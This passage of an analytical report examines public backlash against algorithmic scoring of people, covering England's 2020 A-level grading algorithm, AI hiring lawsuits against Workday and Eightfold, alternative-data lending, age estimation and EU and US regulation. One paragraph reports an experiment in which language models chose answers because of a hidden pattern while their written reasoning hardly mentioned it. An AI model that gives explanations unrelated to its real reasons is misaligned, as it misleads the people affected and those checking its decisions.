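| C | 74.2% | 79.1% | ranks 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 92.3% | ranks 29–32 |
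| E | 95.5% | 96.9% | ranks 33–34 |
| Fail | 100% | 100% | rank 35 |

This calculation used the teachers' ranking of students but not their grades. The student in last place failed because 4 of the school's 89 earlier students had failed, even if the teacher had expected a pass. Ofqual could then move students near a boundary up or down a grade to keep national results in line. It gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, where past results were too few to be reliable, and left those grades unchanged in the smallest classes.

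### Four days in August

Students got their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments and 2.2% were higher. Of 274,566 students, 177,196 (about 65%) had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

Yet students as a group had done slightly better than the year before, with the share of grades at A or above rising by 2.4 percentage points. They had lost only by comparison with their teachers' assessments, which would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. Whether a result is favourable therefore depends on what people compare it with. Ofqual compared the results with previous years, while students compared them with what their teachers thought they deserved.

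Students protested, and Kelly's *A tale of two algorithms* (2021) also describes a barrage of appeals and legal action. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them that night after the education secretary objected. On 17 August it announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned their models.

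### Was it the grades or the way Ofqual decided them?

The replacement is good evidence that results mattered. It lowered nobody's grade and it stayed in place, though it did little about the complaint that the algorithm favoured private schools. Private schools had more small classes, so more of their students kept their teachers' grades under the algorithm. It put 48.7% of grades at private schools at A or better, compared with 22.0% at sixth form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 18-year-olds. Under the replacement, the figures were 60.4% and 31.5%. The gap grew from 27 to 29 percentage points, although it narrowed in relative terms.

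But results cannot be the whole explanation, because exams disappoint many students every year and the exam system survives. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the difference in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them do badly on the day and get a B. The algorithm had to give 200 of them a B without an exam, and all 1,000 could reasonably see themselves as A students. The same number get a B either way, but students who sit the exam have a chance to affect their result.

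Better predictions might not have helped much. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results and found it about as accurate as ordinary marking, though the test assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. Taylor told the MPs that the mistake "was to believe that this would ever be acceptable to the public". He had a reason to say this, because it moved blame from Ofqual's algorithm to the ministers who had cancelled the exams. Still, all four British models failed in much the same way despite different designs.

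People also objected to being judged on data about others. A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a grade because of what other students had done years before. Kiviat's respondents had the same complaint about insurers that grouped them with people who behaved worse than they did.

The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's review *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* concludes that a key cause of the anger was the belief that the models penalised poorer students. The exam regulators' own checks found that the gaps between groups had not widened. However, they had looked mainly at group totals and reviewed few individual results before publication, and the media reported individual cases.

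### Losers who never meet

When Dana's lender refused her a loan, other lenders were refusing other people for other reasons. She doesn't know who those people are, has no national figure to quote, and may not want her friends to know she was refused. She can also try another lender. The A-level students all got their grades on the same morning and had one regulator to blame. Many needed the grades for a university place within weeks, so they had good reason to act immediately, and their parents and teachers were angry too.

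The reversal also created losers, because students whose schools had graded cautiously now competed with students whose schools had been generous. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was getting far more complaints about the reversal than about the original results, some from students whose schools refused to discuss their grades. One MP's account is weak evidence, but the students were each in dispute with a different school, and their complaints did not bring down the new scheme.

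People harmed by a scoring system can still win when they are scattered, if somebody puts their cases together. The Dutch parents dealt with the tax office one family at a time and waited years until a parliamentary committee examined their treatment. Millions of GM drivers had no contact with one another, but a newspaper investigation and state prosecutors treated them as a single case. Whether the people harmed are concentrated or scattered therefore seems to affect how quickly a backlash comes more than whether one comes, though a handful of cases cannot establish this.

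### People who gain and still object

People can object to a procedure even when the result is good. Martin and Waldman's participants rated a good result at −34 when race had helped to produce it, far below a bad result reached without using race. An appeal barely improved the ratings. However, participants were judging decisions about strangers, and someone who had just got the job might be more forgiving.

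The high scorers in Loefflad and Grossklags's experiment judged their own results, but those who felt more uncomfortable about the data collection rated the procedure as less fair and the system as less legitimate, even though they had benefited from it. The high scorers' average legitimacy rating of 3.34 was also below the 3.78 that players gave the open version of the earlier Munich game, in which the score had no use outside the game. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the lower rating is consistent with the idea that people dislike a score that affects unrelated decisions, even when it helps them.

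The same thing may happen outside the laboratory, in car insurance. Drivers with good credit pay less because insurers use credit records, yet most of Kiviat's respondents did not call the practice fair. Unless most drivers pay more because of it, some of those respondents were saving money, perhaps without knowing it.

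## Which AI-based assessments of people are likely to meet backlash?

Lenders, insurers and landlords mostly score deliberately recorded facts, such as a late payment, a sudden stop or an eviction case. AI models can also draw conclusions about people from their CVs, their faces or the videos they have watched, and companies already use such models on job applicants, borrowers and users of online platforms. Reactions to older scores give some idea of which of these uses people will resist.

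### What AI changes

AI can be used to judge people from almost any trace they leave. Suppose Dana applies for a job at another hospital with an eight-month gap in her CV from when she was ill. She never mentions the illness, but a model trained on past hiring might rank people with gaps lower. She could not dispute the data, because the gap is real. The theory of contextual integrity would not help her much either, since she sent her CV to the employer so that it could judge her. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue in *What's Privacy Good for?* that the theory covers the passing on of a fact such as someone's age, but not what a model infers from other data.

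Explanations also become less reliable when a language model does the scoring. A lender that uses a points table can take the reasons for a low score straight from the arithmetic, but a language model can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with the result. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but a hiring tool with the same fault could list lack of experience as the reason for Dana's low rank when the real reason was the gap. Her appeal would then address the wrong objection.

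Many companies can also rely on the same model. If three employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject only one in 1,000. If they share a model that makes the same mistakes every time, all three will reject one in ten. In practice, the mistakes would not match perfectly, because the tools compare applicants with particular job adverts.

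Finally, general-purpose models are easier to reuse. To use a loan scorecard for hiring, a company would have to collect new data and calculate new weights, but it can often redirect a general-purpose model by rewriting its instructions. Employees suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, over layoffs allege a kind of reuse. They say that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, and that Meta used the score to decide whom to dismiss (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

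### The harms that students expect

Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students what could go wrong when AI infers personal data. Each participant considered either software that predicts which students will drop out of a course or software that picks the best job candidate. The study covered six kinds of inferred data: demographics, personality, emotional state, motivation, creativity and problem-solving, and physical or cognitive impairment. For each kind, participants rated 14 possible harms, such as bias, stereotyping, manipulation and stress, from −2 (strongly disagree that it could happen) to 2.

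On average, students expected almost all of the harms when AI inferred demographics, emotions or impairments, but they mostly regarded only data on emotions and impairments as inherently private. Someone can therefore not mind others knowing their age and still object to software that uses it to judge them.

Students thought it harmful to use AI assessments of motivation and problem-solving to predict who would drop out, but not to decide whom to hire. Relevance alone does not explain the difference, because motivation is surely related to dropping out. Perhaps students expect employers to select people, but expect a college to teach everyone it has admitted.

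In the dropout scenario, women were more concerned than men that using personality traits would lead to inaccurate decisions (1.10 compared with 0.58). Non-white students tended to think motivation was an unreliable basis for predictions, while white students tended to disagree.

The study probably overstates resistance. Its questions covered only harms, and it is easy to agree that something "can" lead to bias. The students also had nothing to gain from the software, and people who agree that it could do harm may still be willing to use it. The results are better evidence of which data will provoke backlash than of how strong the backlash will be.

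### The Workday lawsuit

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. One feature compares the skills on an applicant's CV with those in the job advert and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using Workday's screening tools and never succeeded. He sued Workday in February 2023, and he and other applicants allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability.

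The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, but several of its rulings have favoured the applicants. In July 2024 it let them sue Workday as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that this ruling covers what Workday's own AI does, not screening by criteria that an employer chose. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. On 22 June 2026 she held that California law could apply to jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let one applicant argue that the software treats gaps in employment, such as Dana's, as a sign of disability.

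More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer decides whether to turn the features on. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

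Workday says that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection is poor evidence that the software was at fault, but applicants also cannot tell from the result whether a model assessed them, which makes it hard for anyone to object.

### Are hidden applicant scores credit reports?

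A second lawsuit does not depend on proving discrimination. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, in January 2026. They allege in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* that the company rates applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", using their applications as well as sources such as social media profiles, location and device activity. They also say that employers typically look only at people with high scores, and that applicants get no chance to see or correct the information.

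The claim depends on two definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act:

1. A *consumer report* is more than a record of debts. It includes any information from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, personal characteristics or way of life that a company uses to help decide on credit, insurance or a job.
2. A *consumer reporting agency* is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, in order to supply it to others.

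If Eightfold gathers outside data about applicants and sells employers a score based on it, both definitions seem to fit. Eightfold replies that it only makes software. It argues that the Act does not cover tools that employers use internally to analyse what applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It has also said that candidates can view and correct errors, as HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026) reports. Much therefore depends on whether Eightfold's scores draw on anything besides what applicants and employers supply.

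TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter, not courts applying a decades-old law. The plaintiffs can answer that Congress passed that law partly because it feared computerised files. Eightfold moved the case to a federal court in San Francisco and asked it in April to dismiss the claims. The plaintiffs' legal theory was still untested at the start of October, when Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described what would follow if the court accepted it.

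A win for the plaintiffs would give Dana better protection as a job applicant than she had as a renter, because an employer must warn applicants before rejecting them over a consumer report. She could remove a job she never held from her profile. It is less clear how she could dispute a rating of 2 out of 5, since it is a prediction and there is no record to check it against. The claim could still change the industry, because the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to National Law Review. For a million applicants, that would be $100 million to $1 billion.

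Kistler told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me." Claims Journal reports that experts see applicants' ignorance as one possible reason there are few lawsuits, even though surveys suggest that over 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring. At that rate, someone who refused to be scored would give up much of the job market.

### Lending beyond the credit score

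Lenders have a stronger reason to look for new data, because credit records leave out millions of people. The U.S. online lending platform Upstart has used education and work history alongside credit records. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart's own comparison with a traditional model. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower on average.

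People still objected to some of the data. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's quotes for applicants who were identical except for where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. The center's complaint resembled the one Kiviat's respondents made about insurers, that a company was judging people by the group it had put them in. Upstart later agreed to let outside experts monitor its lending for discrimination.

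Digital lending in Kenya, which relies heavily on new kinds of data in place of credit records, is widely used but has drawn criticism. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports on nine months of research among lenders in Nairobi, where companies build scores from sources such as mobile payments. About a third of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, but critics accuse digital lenders of charging more than 100% a year, invading borrowers' privacy and publicly shaming them to collect debts. Some borrowers change their SIM cards to cope with their debts, and default rates have reached 40%. Safaricom holds over 95% of the country's telecoms and financial technology data, which makes it hard for borrowers to avoid.

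These complaints concern prices and debt collection more than scores, so a fairer model would not resolve most of them. The scores still matter, because a lender that collects phone data to assess risk may also be able to use it to pressure borrowers. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study from Rwanda in which a model using only phone top-ups performed about as well as models using much more personal data. If that holds elsewhere, lenders could reach people without credit records while avoiding the data most likely to cause offence.

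American borrowers know that lenders score them, though they probably don't always know what information the scores are based on. They can correct their credit files, and someone with a good file can choose a lender that uses only that. People without a credit record, whom the new models are supposed to help, have fewer lenders to choose from.

### Guessing a user's age

Age estimation affects far more people at once. Since July 2025, Britain has required platforms to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful content, and since December 2025 Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Platforms can check identity documents or estimate ages from selfies or behaviour. YouTube began estimating ages from behaviour in the United States in August 2025, using signs such as the videos people search for and how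 long they have had an account. Adults misclassified as children can correct the mistake with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie.

Age-estimation systems inevitably make mistakes near the age limit. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average in estimating ages from visa photographs, and the algorithms were nearly always less accurate for women. Suppose a platform uses a similar system whose errors follow the same bell curve at every age.

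| Age a person must appear to be | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 40% | about 30% |
| 21 | about 15% | about 60% |

Newer systems may do better, but a stricter limit will still wrongly reject more young adults as it catches more children. Someone aged 30 would rarely fail, so the burden falls on a narrow group of young adults.

An adult who fails an age estimate can usually appeal by showing an identity document. Unlike most appeals against a score, this can settle the matter conclusively. People still resist it because they have to hand over more sensitive data than the estimate used. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

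In February 2026 Discord announced that it would treat users worldwide as teenagers unless it could establish that they were adults. Many users protested, and the company postponed the change. The protesters probably remembered an earlier data breach and expected to have to show an identity document, although Discord said that most adults would not need to. They were not reacting to their own results, because Discord had not yet misjudged most of them.

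In Britain, more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the law behind the age checks, and downloads of software that hides a user's location jumped. The government said it would keep the law. Angry users were less of a threat to it than to a company, which could lose their business.

Age estimation provoked a much larger public reaction than hidden hiring scores, though it should be easier to accept. People know about the checks and can contest them, a face is a reasonable clue to age, and few people dispute that some content is unsuitable for children. Part of the reason for the reaction is surely that so many people faced the checks at once, much as the English students were all affected together in 2020. Another is that people feared their data would be reused. Once a platform has a document linking a name to an account, thieves can steal it and officials can ask for it.

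### What the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act bans some social scoring and software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons in the case of emotion software. It allows many other assessments but classes them as high-risk, including AI that selects job applicants, evaluates employees, judges creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, grades students or helps decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them to make decisions about people must tell those people.

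The list does not include car insurance or private landlords' tenant screening. Age estimation is harder to classify. The Act covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, and some EU laws protect age, but legislators may not have had in mind a simple check that someone is over 18.

The duties for systems on this list were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law that amended the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems already on the market by the new date must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

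A hiring tool that a company starts selling in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as nobody changes it much. In the meantime, Europeans can still use their GDPR rights, including the right to contest a score that a company relies on heavily. But the AI Act's protections can hardly make people more accepting of AI hiring before 2028.

### The United States in late 2026

The United States has no equivalent law, and the federal government is withdrawing support for disparate impact claims, one of the main ways to challenge a score. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's legal office argued that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment conflict with the Civil Rights Act. Mills reports that the attorneys general of 14 states replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and enforceable.

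Several states have chosen to make employers disclose their use of AI rather than limit what it may do. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes how Colorado repealed a broad law that would have required employers to assess AI systems for discrimination. Its replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027, mostly requires notice and disclosure. Illinois has required employers to tell applicants and employees about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and Connecticut will require some employers to do so from October 2027. Texas bans employers from using AI with the intent to discriminate, but unequal results alone do not violate its law.

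New York City goes further by requiring annual bias audits of hiring tools. But in December 2025 the state's auditor called the city's enforcement ineffective, and Mills reports that the city issued its first real fines only this year.

The most comprehensive draft of a federal AI law would still let states regulate how employers use AI. An applicant in Colorado in 2027 should therefore find out more than Mobley could when he started applying. But the applicant will have a weaker federal claim if the courts adopt the Justice Department's view of disparate impact.

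### Could AI win people over?

AI assessments might gain acceptance as credit scoring did, by replacing something people liked less. The best evidence comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and applicants rated both kinds of interview about equally.

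These people were applying for real jobs, which makes the result more persuasive than a survey asking people to imagine how they would feel. But human recruiters still decided whom to hire, so the result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which job seekers strongly preferred systems that left the decision to a person. Applicants may like talking to a machine that doesn't rush them, at a time that suits them, and still object if the machine rejects them.

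The argument that AI gives more people access works better for lending than for hiring. Upstart's model approved more people, and many of them presumably did not mind how it reached its decision. AI that ranks applicants for a fixed number of jobs cannot increase the number hired, because each person it moves up the list pushes somebody else down. It can please employers by finding better candidates, but it gives applicants as a group no reason to like it.

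### Predictions that could fail

The table sets out what the evidence suggests for each assessment and what would count against it.

| Assessment | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring scores | More complaints and lawsuits where notice laws tell applicants about the scores | Applicants in those states complain no more than applicants elsewhere |
| Lending models | More resistance to data about education or phone use than to data about bank transactions | Refused borrowers object equally to both |
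| Age estimation | Sudden protest at each new check, mainly against showing documents | Equal protest at platforms that never ask for documents |

The prediction of a backlash against AI hiring tools assumes that secrecy has held complaints back. American credit scoring gives some reason to doubt this, since people who learned about their scores around 2000 asked to see them and did not demand an end to scoring. Job applicants might do the same, and a notice that says only that an employer uses AI gives them little to act on. They are more likely to resist if they learn that a score uses data they never submitted, as critics allege Eightfold's scores do.

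In lending, the main rival explanation is that people like models that approve them. Researchers could test this by asking borrowers about the data before and after telling them the decision. If approved borrowers drop their objections to the use of education data, a favourable outcome matters more to them than the data's relevance. If they still object, as many of Kiviat's respondents objected to credit-based insurance prices, lenders cannot count on wider access to loans to make such data acceptable.

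The prediction about age estimation is the easiest to test, because platforms introduce age checks on known dates and users react within days. The protests may fade once the checks become routine, and it would then be hard to tell whether users accept the checks or have concluded, like the shoppers Turow and colleagues surveyed, that they have no say.
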